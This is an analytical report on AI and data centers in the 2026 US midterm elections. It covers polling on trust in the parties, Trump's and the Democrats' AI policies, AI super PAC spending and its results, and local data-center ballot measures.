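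By autumn voters judged the Republicans more harshly than the Democrats. In the September AP-NORC poll, 55 percent of registered voters called the Republican Party too extreme, and 45 percent said the same of the Democrats. About 6 in 10 thought "focused on helping rich and powerful people" described Republicans very or extremely well, twice the share who thought so of Democrats. Peoples and Sanders (2026), in *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington*, reported in mid-October that voters again had a more negative view of Republicans, though some of the Democratic advantages were small. AP's survey of people who voted likewise found that Democrats were not much more popular than the Republicans they had just beaten.

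People who dislike both parties, whom political reporters call "double haters", may still vote for one. According to the CNN report, they favoured Republicans by a wide margin in 2022, when a Democrat was president. In 2026 they were motivated more by opposition to Republicans than by enthusiasm for Democrats. Double haters who trusted neither party on AI therefore probably still preferred one party in the election.

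Voters with a negative view of both parties were too few to account for everyone who trusted neither on AI. The AP-NORC poll found that roughly a quarter of adults had a negative view of both parties. If the same was true of voters, and all of them answered "neither" on AI, they would make up 25 of the 43 points, or 58 percent of the "neither" group. If a more realistic 70 percent of them gave that answer, they would make up 41 percent of the group. Even in the extreme case, 18 percent of all voters did not have a negative view of both parties but still trusted neither on AI.

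### Whether the distrust is about AI

A high "neither" figure on AI would reflect the subject itself if it were clearly higher than the figures for other issues in the same poll, if the extra "neither" answers came from people who had formed an opinion of the parties on AI rather than people who were unsure, and if the difference appeared among voters who like one of the parties. Voters who like neither party have a reason to reject both on every issue.

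Forty-three percent is not remarkable by itself. The Republic's article reported that 31 percent of adults trusted Republicans on the economy, and Beaumont and Sanders put the Democratic figure for February at 26 percent. If both figures come from the same survey, as seems likely, 43 percent of adults chose neither party on the economy, which coincidentally matches the figure CNN later reported for AI. The AP-NORC remainder may include people who trusted both parties equally or gave no answer. Still, Americans had clearly noticed the economy, so a share this large does not by itself show that voters had failed to notice AI.

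The parties were close on the economy as well as on AI. Pew found in July that neither party led on economic issues, though Republicans had been ahead before Trump's second term. A tie differs from a large "neither" share, because the public can be evenly split with almost everyone taking a side. A tie can also end quickly, and by late September about 4 in 10 registered voters preferred Democrats on the economy.

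Comparisons within a single poll are better evidence because the date, sample and question format are the same. They also set an upper limit on how many people reject both parties on every issue. Those people are all counted among the people who reject both parties on the issue where this is least common, so there can't be more of them than that.

In Navigator's October poll, 44 percent of respondents chose neither party on AI. The poll's immigration result means that at most 20 of those 44 points, or 45 percent of the group, can be people who never choose a party. The remaining 24 points or more chose a party on immigration. In Quinnipiac's poll, at least 69 percent of the voters who chose neither party on AI chose one on immigration. In both polls, then, most of these people were willing to trust a party on at least one issue.

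CNN's earlier poll is less reassuring because its upper limit is above 30 points. Compared with the exit poll's 43 percent, that means 70 percent or more of the "neither" answers could come from people who reject both parties on every issue. The comparison is between two different surveys, one of adults and one of voters, but CNN's earlier poll is probably closer in format to the exit poll than Quinnipiac's is.

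The extra "neither" answers on AI seem specific to the subject, but most do not look like distrust. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share of voters who picked neither party was 16 points higher on AI than on the average issue, and voters with no opinion accounted for about 11 of those points. Answers on government corruption came closer to the pattern real distrust would produce.

NBC's March poll, in which a third of voters chose "neither", is the best evidence on the other side. Smith reported that voters did not think either party was doing a good job on AI policy. In the same poll, 57 percent of voters said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and 34 percent said the opposite. Of the subjects NBC tested, only the Democratic Party and Iran were less popular than AI. Some of the voters who chose "neither" surely distrusted both parties on AI in particular, though others probably had no opinion.

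## What the two parties offered voters on AI

By November 2026, Trump had signed several executive orders on AI, and Democratic legislatures in California, New York and Colorado had passed laws on it. But it was hard to tell what either party as a whole would do, because prominent members of each party were divided on the main question, whether governments should set binding rules for the companies that build AI.

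### The Trump administration and its Republican critics

The Trump administration wanted companies to build AI quickly and with few federal rules. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, an action plan with more than 90 proposed federal measures. Its main aims were to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centers and export American AI. But the plan also called for federal scientists to test leading models for national security risks.

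Trump defended this approach more bluntly as the election neared. In August 2026, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), he posted that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". At a summit with technology companies a few weeks before Navigator Research's October survey, he argued that AI companies should "self-regulate", and he signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quoted his September post saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president.

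State laws were an obstacle to this policy, and a president can't cancel them by executive order. Congress can override them, which lawyers call preemption, and courts can strike them down. House Republicans tried preemption in May 2025, when they passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the opposition, because some of the provision's supporters gave up on it after a compromise collapsed shortly before the vote. Still, the vote left Republicans without a national rule to replace the state laws.

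In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. States whose laws his administration considered too burdensome could also lose some federal broadband funding. He asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, but told them to exempt certain laws, including those on child safety.

Several well-known Republicans opposed him on this. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee sponsored the amendment that removed the ten-year ban. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers submit their most advanced systems to federal testing before release. Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reported that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed preemption and had failed to pass an AI "bill of rights". The administration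 told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed an AI safety bill there.

Exports of advanced computer chips caused a separate dispute. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful AI chips to China, and some House Republicans responded with a bill that would let Congress block such sales. Voters seem to have leaned towards the critics. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on a June survey of 1,023 likely voters, found that 64 percent wanted the government to restrict sales of advanced chips when national security required it, while 25 percent wanted it to maximise exports.

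Self-regulation was hard to sell even to Republicans. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November 2025 survey of 2,257 likely voters, 70 percent distrusted AI companies to give safety enough priority, as did 58 percent of Republicans. Demand Progress is a progressive advocacy group, so it had a reason to publish that result. But Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI action plan, told Politico after leaving the White House that most Republican voters were "not buying this idea" that having no regulation was best.

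### Democratic proposals and the party's ties to industry

Democrats had no president in office to set the party's position on AI, so voters had to piece it together from state laws, bills in Congress and candidates' platforms.

The most concrete offers were state laws. California's, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Colorado passed a law in 2024 about discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending.

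Some of the legislators behind these laws ran for Congress in 2026. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) lists Scott Wiener, who wrote California's transparency law and ran for a House seat in San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of the Colorado law who ran in the state's 8th District. Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for the House in Manhattan.

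Other Democratic candidates wanted to go much further than any state had. Abdul El-Sayed, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election, Curi reported. In Minnesota, Matt Little supported a national ban on building data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had called for a national halt to new data centers in December 2025.

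None of this was settled party policy. Newsom had vetoed a tougher safety bill by Wiener in 2024, after AI companies and investors campaigned against it. Eight California Democrats in the House had asked him to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, whose seat Wiener later ran for, had also criticised the bill. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's law with reservations, and in 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

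These Democrats did not share Trump's view that companies should regulate themselves. Newsom signed a safety law a year after his veto, though it relies more on disclosure than on direct limits. Democrats argued among themselves mostly about how strict the rules should be and how much weight to give an industry based in California. Voters could easily miss the difference from Trump's position during a campaign, because a Democrat who wants light rules can sound much like a Republican who wants few.

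Several of the better-known AI bills in Congress had sponsors from both parties. Besides his testing bill with Blumenthal, Hawley worked with Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, on a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Bipartisan bills may be more likely to pass, but they do less to help voters tell the parties apart. Republican states had passed AI laws too. In 2025, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas signed one that prohibits developing AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm.

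### Approval of Trump's handling of AI

Most voters disapproved of what Trump was doing on AI. Four autumn polls put disapproval between 52 and 57 percent, although they used different samples and slightly different questions. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) measured whether people thought he had handled AI well or poorly, while the others measured approval. The Reuters/Ipsos figures in the table come from EconoTimes.

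| Poll | Date | Sample | Approve or "well" | Disapprove or "poorly" | Neither answer given | Approval among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Poll | Published 14 September | 1,000 Americans | 23% | 57% | 20% | 29% |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters | 19% | 52% | 29% | 27% |
| Navigator Research | 1–5 October | Americans | 33% | 52% | 15% | 39% |
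| Reuters/Ipsos | November | Registered voters | 26% | 56% | 18% | 32% |

The polls agree much less about approval, which ranges from 19 to 33 percent. Navigator and *Trump and AI* found the same disapproval, but approval was 14 points higher in Navigator, and the share of people who took no side was 14 points lower. Some of Trump's supporters probably chose "not sure" in *Trump and AI* and approved in Navigator. Navigator is a progressive project, and the Democratic firm Global Strategy Group ran its December 2025 survey of 1,000 registered voters. Its result was still the best for Trump of the four polls, so there is no sign that Navigator's sponsors pushed the approval figure down.

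*Trump and AI* (2026), a single page of results, needs more caution because it names no pollster or sponsor. Its layout and description of the method closely match those of AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey that also had 1,007 likely voters. The institute is a nonprofit that conducts its own polls, so it is a plausible source. However, Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) and the Demand Progress survey have almost the same layout, which suggests that several groups used one contractor or template. All three groups favour tighter rules for AI companies. If one of them paid for *Trump and AI*, it had an interest in showing that voters were unhappy with Trump and might not have published the opposite result.

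The survey's overall result is still usable because three other polls found about as much disapproval, but its party breakdown has no such support. Among Democrats, 4 percent approved of Trump's AI policy and 86 percent disapproved. Among Republicans, 40 percent approved, 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent were unsure. In the same survey, 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, so at least 37 percent of Republicans approved of his performance without approving of his AI policy.

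That gap is too big to be sampling error. The survey's margin of error was 4 points overall, and it would be roughly 7 for Republicans if they made up a third of the sample. Most of the missing approval had gone to "not sure" rather than to disapproval. Many Republicans were undecided about a policy their own president had been promoting for almost two years, rather than in revolt against it.

The survey also asked voters whether safety or innovation mattered more in AI, and which of the two Trump put first. Seventy-six percent chose safety and 12 percent chose innovation, with little difference between the parties. Fifty-five percent thought Trump gave priority to innovation, 13 percent thought he gave it to safety, and 32 percent were unsure. Among Republicans, 42 percent said innovation and 28 percent said safety. These answers suggest that most voters had a rough idea of Trump's position,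 and that it differed from their own. However, a forced choice between two good things exaggerates how far apart people are, and someone who picks safety may not want much regulation.

Voters who disapproved of Trump did not automatically trust Democrats on AI, just as they did not automatically vote for Democrats in the House election. UMass found that the share who thought he had handled AI poorly had risen by 7 points since March, which gave Democrats more potential supporters on the issue. To win them over, Democrats would have had to offer something voters recognised as an alternative.

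### The AI super PACs

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would be elected to the next Congress, mainly through super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts to support or oppose candidates, as long as it doesn't give money to their campaigns or coordinate its spending with them. Two court rulings in 2010 led to the creation of these committees. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but a donor can be a company or nonprofit whose own funding is hard to trace.

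The AI groups copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, spending heavily against candidates who wanted regulations the industry disliked, and helping allies in both parties. The threat of such spending can work even when little is spent, because a legislator who has seen a colleague lose may decide that a bill isn't worth the risk.

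Two networks with opposite aims dominated the field:

- **Leading the Future** wanted light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. It began in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.
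- **Public First** wanted stronger safeguards. Its donors included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who gave $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

Some of the money was hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarised Sledge's finding that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleged that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules.

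The Leading the Future network supported Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through another called American Mission. The Public First network used Jobs and Democracy to support Democrats and Defending Our Values to support Republicans. An industry that will depend on Congress for years has good reason to maintain relationships with both parties, but this meant that neither party could present itself as the opponent of AI money in general.

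*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) used the database Tech Influence Watch to report that AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That was a record for the industry, but only about 2 percent of the $3.69 billion in outside spending on House and Senate races reported in *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (Semblen, 2026).

Most of their money went into primaries, where few people vote and a large advertising budget has more effect. The two main networks spent $50.7 million there. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of that, or 42 percent, was for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Public First spent about $15 million on his side. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to stop him, apparently to warn other state legislators against writing laws like the RAISE Act. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*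 (Stan, 2026) had described punishing such lawmakers as one aim of the industry's spending.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district didn't choose an opponent of regulation, though Leading the Future could call Bores's defeat a success. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Losing candidates naturally look for consolation, but he may be right, since the fight over one Manhattan seat received national attention for months.

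After that the networks became more careful. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. It eventually spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. The same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

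### How their candidates fared

A super PAC's win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because it can raise that rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed this for Fairshake, the crypto group. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. It won about 91 percent of its races overall, and 56 percent of those where money could have made a difference.

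Competitive races are therefore a better test. The next table combines Sataua's results with the race-by-race account in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). It also includes Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside the two main networks. The AI groups supported the candidate during the primary in Nebraska, Alabama and North Carolina.

| Race | Candidate | AI group and spending | November result |
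|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | American Mission and a pro-data center group, $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | American Mission, $590,000 | Conceded |
| North Carolina 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future, $509,000 | Conceded |
| Florida 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Think Big, $260,000 | Won |
| Florida 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Defending Our Values, $857,000 | Lost |
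| Alabama 2nd District | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First, $960,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Defending Our Values, $274,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Gabe Evans (R) | Public First, $600,000 against him | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, $1 million | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Lost |
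| Iowa Senate | Ashley Hinson (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Roger Marshall (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 | Lost |

About $5.9 million of the $6.2 million that Leading the Future and its allies spent in these races went to candidates who lost, most of it to Graham. White estimates the AI money behind her at $4.1 million and Sataua at $4.8 million. Either figure is the most the industry spent on a competitive general election race. The money may have backfired, since her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and used the donations against her.

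Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but its own record was not much better than the industry's. Only about a third of the $2.7 million the table lists for it went to the winning side. Its best result, Rutinel's victory over Evans in Colorado, came from opposing a Republican in a very good year for Democrats.

Party explains the results in the table better than AI does. Democrats won every race except Nebraska's, where the Republican's main opponent was an independent. Elsewhere, Republicans lost whether their money came from the network that wanted light rules or the one that wanted strict rules. If the same sums had gone to Democrats in those races, both networks could have claimed success. The races were also not fair tests of the groups' views on AI. Curi found that the two main networks' television and digital advertisements largely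 avoided the subject.

### Whether voters had a clear contrast

The best argument that the parties offered voters a choice on AI starts with Trump, the most visible politician in the country. He wanted companies to regulate themselves, and his administration tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own. The states whose laws he objected to most, including California and Colorado, were run by Democrats. Voters who wanted stricter rules therefore had a simple reason to elect a Congress that would oppose him. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI.

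Some contests gave voters a choice on AI. In Colorado's 8th District, a sponsor of the state's AI law ran against an incumbent whom Newsweek counted among the Republicans most favourable to AI. A Senate candidate in Michigan wanted to ban superintelligence. A Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, attacked Republicans in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania over their records on AI.

The parties were also far apart on data centers. Newsweek used votes and public statements to score every member of Congress on AI from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Some Republicans still tried to narrow the gap before the election. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to keep households and small businesses from paying for the power grid upgrades that data centers need, but it failed to pass.

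On the other four subjects that Newsweek scored, the average Republican and the average Democrat were close: safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security. These subjects cover most of what governments could do about AI itself. Similar averages don't prove that the parties were alike, since one party could average 3 because all its members were moderates, and the other because half scored 1 and half scored 5. Either way, a voter couldn't tell where a candidate stood from the candidate's party.

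Super PAC spending could have misled voters about where the parties stood on AI. In Florida's 25th District, the network favoring light regulation supported the Democrat, while the one favoring stronger safeguards spent more than three times as much on the Republican. In Colorado, the safeguards network supported the Democratic side. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation, ran advertisements against candidates of both parties in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California. Voters could reasonably have concluded from these advertisements that the problem was particular politicians rather than one party.

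Trump and the Democrats who had made AI their cause clearly disagreed. Most of Congress was similarly divided on data centers, but much less so on safety rules. Trump was not on the ballot, and many of the candidates had said little about AI or disagreed with their party's best-known figures. Voters who wanted strict rules had better odds with a Democrat, but they had to check the individual candidate's position to be confident.

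## How much AI and data centers weighed in the vote

The 43 percent figure does not measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters when they decide how to vote. Someone can distrust both parties on AI without considering AI when choosing a candidate. Other 2026 results do measure salience, though at first they seem to contradict each other. About 1 percent of voters put AI ahead of every other issue, but more than half called data centers a major factor in their vote, and almost every community that voted on data centers chose to restrict them.

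The results seem to contradict each other mostly because they measure different things. A pollster can ask voters to name their most important issue, or ask whether a particular issue was a factor in their vote. In a local ballot measure, people vote on the issue itself, without having to weigh it against candidates or other issues.

### The single most important issue

In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters chose the biggest issue facing the country from a randomly ordered list of 16 named issues. One percent chose AI, and 29 percent chose the cost of living. When Echelon asked for the second biggest issue, another 3 percent chose AI, bringing its total to 4 percent, level with taxes and drug abuse. Sampling error on a share this small is less than 1 point, too little to move AI far up the list.

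AI did no better in post-election polling, where it came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. Brent Buchanan, the founder of Cygnal, described the polling in a Newsweek webinar covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

Figures were slightly higher when pollsters asked about data centers instead of AI. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cited an October NBC News poll in which 3 percent called AI data centers the country's most important issue. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) cited a late-October TrueDot.ai survey of 1,952 registered voters, in which 3 percent named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, placing the issue 14th of 15. OpenAI, which needs data centers to run its models, paid for that survey and had an interest in a low figure, but NBC's poll also found 3 percent.

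Top-issue questions allow each person only one answer, so an issue that everybody ranked second would score zero. They also separate concerns that voters may connect. Someone who fears that a new data center will raise their electricity bill may well answer "cost of living", and Reason argued that anger about data centers was feeding a wider anger about prices.

### One factor among several

CBS News found in its exit poll that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Lundry reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and 33 percent called them a major one, for a total of 56 percent. In AP's survey, about 1 in 4 called AI data centers crucial.

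NBC and CBS both reported that 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community, and AP reported about three-quarters. The figures are close enough to suggest that the outlets shared interviews, as ABC and AP seem to have done, so these are probably not three independent findings.

Factor questions let voters rate several issues as important, while top-issue questions make them choose one. In NBC's exit poll, 90 percent of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran, 73 percent immigration enforcement, and 56 percent AI and data centers. These shares add up to 382 percent, so the average voter counted almost four of the five as crucial or major. AI and data centers trailed the other four by at least 17 points.

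TrueDot ran a split-ballot experiment that shows how much question wording matters. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked "how much" only of those who said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced their vote. With about 975 people in each half, the 24-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. OpenAI's sponsorship does not explain the gap either, because it applied to both halves.

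The gap probably exists because people asked "how much" feel encouraged to name some amount. Asking first whether there was any influence makes it easier to answer "none", as in Bishop's experiment with the fictitious Public Affairs Act. NBC's 56 percent is very close to TrueDot's 57. If the exit poll question inflated the answer by the same proportion, about 32 percent of voters, still a large group, would have named AI and data centers as an influence after a yes-or-no question. This is a rough guess because the two questions differ.

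Even when voters answer sincerely, their answers don't show how the issue affected their vote. A loyal Democrat who was never going to vote Republican can truthfully call data centers crucial, and so can a Republican who wants more of them built. People are also poor judges of why they voted as they did.

### Votes on data centers themselves

In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election reference site Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 local ballot contests about data centers on 3 November. The side that wanted to limit data centers won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including five full bans and 12 partial bans, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them.

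Four of those 13 were in Wilmington, Ohio, where the city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on each rezoning. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but, according to Lundry, voters still overturned all four rezonings by about 80 percent.

Other counts differ a little. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, found that opponents had won 46 of 47 by 13 November, a total that includes six measures from earlier in the year. Lundry also reports 46 of 47 in Redbud Consulting's separately compiled tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), but all of those measures were decided on 3 November, so the match is a coincidence. About half of the measures Lundry counts beyond Bonatesta's total seem to come from Maine, where Lundry counts seven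 moratoriums and Bonatesta three, plus a partial ban.

Most of the contests were not close. In Lundry's count the restricting side took 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. Its share depended on how directly the ballot put the question:

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restricting |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
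| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| General rule on large developments or zoning | 5 | 51% |

The table leaves out one measure, in Perry, Ohio, that set financial conditions for data centers seeking tax breaks and passed with 87 percent of the vote. The side favoring restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. That result may reflect dislike of the procedure more than support for data centers.

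The places that voted are a poor sample of the country. More than 100 million people voted in the 2022 midterms, so if turnout was similar in 2026, fewer than 3 in 1,000 voters voted in these contests. Many of those people lived near a proposed site, and in several places opponents had organised to get the question on the ballot.

A ballot measure also shows which side people are on better than it shows how much they care. Most voters came to choose a governor, senator or representative, and marking one more box took almost no effort. The residents who collected signatures clearly cared a great deal, but a petition doesn't need many of them. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force December votes on two bond plans worth up to $55 billion, McCauley reported.

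### How all these results can be true

Suppose that 100 voters all rank the cost of living first and data centers fourth, and that 76 of them oppose having a data center nearby. None would name data centers as their top issue, but all 100 could call them a major factor, and a local ban would pass 76 to 24. These results differ even though every voter answered honestly and none changed their mind.

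The subject of the question also varied between AI, data centers and the two together, as the next table shows.

| Source | What voters decided | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | Biggest issue facing the country | AI | 1% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centers | 3% |
| TrueDot.ai, October | Most important issue in their vote | Data centers | 3% |
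| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | AI | 1% |
| NBC exit poll | Whether it was a crucial or major factor | AI and data centers | 56% |
| TrueDot.ai, asked directly | How much candidates' positions influenced them | Data centers | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot.ai, yes-or-no question first | Whether candidates' positions influenced them | Data centers | 33% |
| Local ballot measures | Whether to restrict data centers | Data centers | Restricting side won 40 of 41 |

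No measure in the table isolates AI as a factor in the vote. NBC's 56 percent covers AI and data centers together, so some of those voters may have cared about the construction of a data center and hardly at all about the technology. Many voters were concerned about data centers, but very few considered them their main concern. The only evidence on AI apart from data centers comes from the top-issue questions, which suggest that it was not a prominent issue for voters.

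### Who opposed a local data center

In CBS's exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, Lundry reported. CBS News found big majorities opposed in every Senate battleground, and majorities in cities, suburbs and rural areas were also opposed.

Other polls found less opposition, partly because more people took no side. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quoted an October CNBC poll in which 63 percent of voters opposed a nearby AI data center and 13 percent supported one. If the remaining 24 percent split evenly, opposition would reach 75 percent, about the same as in the exit poll. Among MAGA supporters, 40 percent opposed one and 29 percent supported one.

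Opposition to nearby data centers grew quickly before the vote. In Politico's October poll, half of Americans opposed having one within three miles of their home, up from 28 percent in January.

Voters also oppose data centers more when they are closer to home. In a Stockton University poll cited by Lundry, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. Candidates for Congress mostly deal with national policy, so a landslide vote against a local site is less useful as a guide for a Senate candidate than for a town council.

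### The Ohio Senate race

Ohio is the best-known case for the claim that data centers moved votes. It had more of the local ballot measures than any other state. Sherrod Brown, a Democratic former senator, ran advertisements calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". In August a memo from the Republican senators' campaign committee had reportedly described data centers as an anchor around Husted's neck. Brown won by about five points, and CBS News reported on election night that opponents of a local data center had voted for him.

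That last result would be likely even if the issue had changed no votes, because Democrats are more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers. The next table shows how this could happen. The party sizes are ABC's national figures and the opposition rates are from CBS's national exit poll, so Ohio's may differ. The numbers in the last column are invented, on the assumption that people within each party voted the same way whatever they thought of data centers.

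| Party | Share of voters | Opposed a local data center | Voted for Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 34% | 87% | 95% |
| Independents | 33% | 78% | 56% |
| Republicans | 33% | 62% | 5% |

In this example, Brown wins by about five points overall. He takes 57 percent of voters who oppose a local data center and 37 percent of everyone else. Party accounts for all of that 20-point gap.

Characteristics other than party could also produce such a gap. CBS News found that Brown also led by a wide margin among younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly. People worried about money, for example, may have been more likely to oppose a data center, for fear of higher bills, and also more likely to vote against the party in power. Opponents of data centers would then have favored Brown even if the issue did not affect their vote.

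Some voters may also have supported Brown first and then come to oppose data centers because of his advertisements. Exit pollsters interview each person only once, so their results cannot show which view came first.

An even simpler problem is that when about three-quarters of voters share an opinion, whoever wins will nearly always have won that group. If 76 percent of Ohio's voters opposed a local data center and Brown had won only half of them, he would have needed about 60 percent of the rest to reach his overall result, which was unlikely for a Democrat who attacked data centers.

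None of this rules out an effect. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so a tie becomes a five-point win if 2.5 percent of voters switch. In principle, the 3 percent who called data centers their top issue could decide such a race. But nearly all of them would otherwise have to have voted for Husted, which is improbable because Democrats are the most opposed to data centers.

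Evidence from other races is mixed. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms. But Reason cited an analysis of advertising in which Democrats who emphasized data centers in their campaigns tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason attributed this to candidates in both parties having turned against data centers, which left Democrats less to gain from the issue. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult races were more willing to emphasize it.

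Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records favourable to AI. But Republicans in Congress generally supported data centers, so many who kept their seats probably had similar records. Comparing the losers with Republicans who won in equally competitive districts would be more informative.

Most Republican voters in CBS's exit poll opposed a data center in their area, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party's candidates, which suggests the issue had limited influence on how they voted. By the national figures, Republicans who opposed a local data center made up about 20 percent of all voters. Where there was a local measure, they could vote against the data center and for their usual party on the same day.

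A proper test in Ohio would require comparing voters of the same party, age and economic outlook who differed on data centers, or interviewing the same people before and after the advertisements ran.

### Whether the same voters distrusted both parties on AI

Opposition to data centers and distrust of both parties on AI were both common in November, but the two views were not necessarily related. Suppose the 76 percent who opposed a local data center and the 43 percent who trusted neither party on AI come from the same electorate. The two shares add up to 119 percent, so at least 19 percent of voters held both views, and at most 43 percent did. Between 44 and 100 percent of the "neither" voters therefore opposed a local data center.

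Among all voters, 76 percent opposed data centers. If that opinion were unrelated to trust in the parties on AI, the same share of "neither" voters would be opposed. A news report that three-quarters of "neither" voters opposed data centers would therefore not be evidence of a link. Only a crosstab of the two questions could show whether the rate was higher among these voters, and without one the link is unproven.

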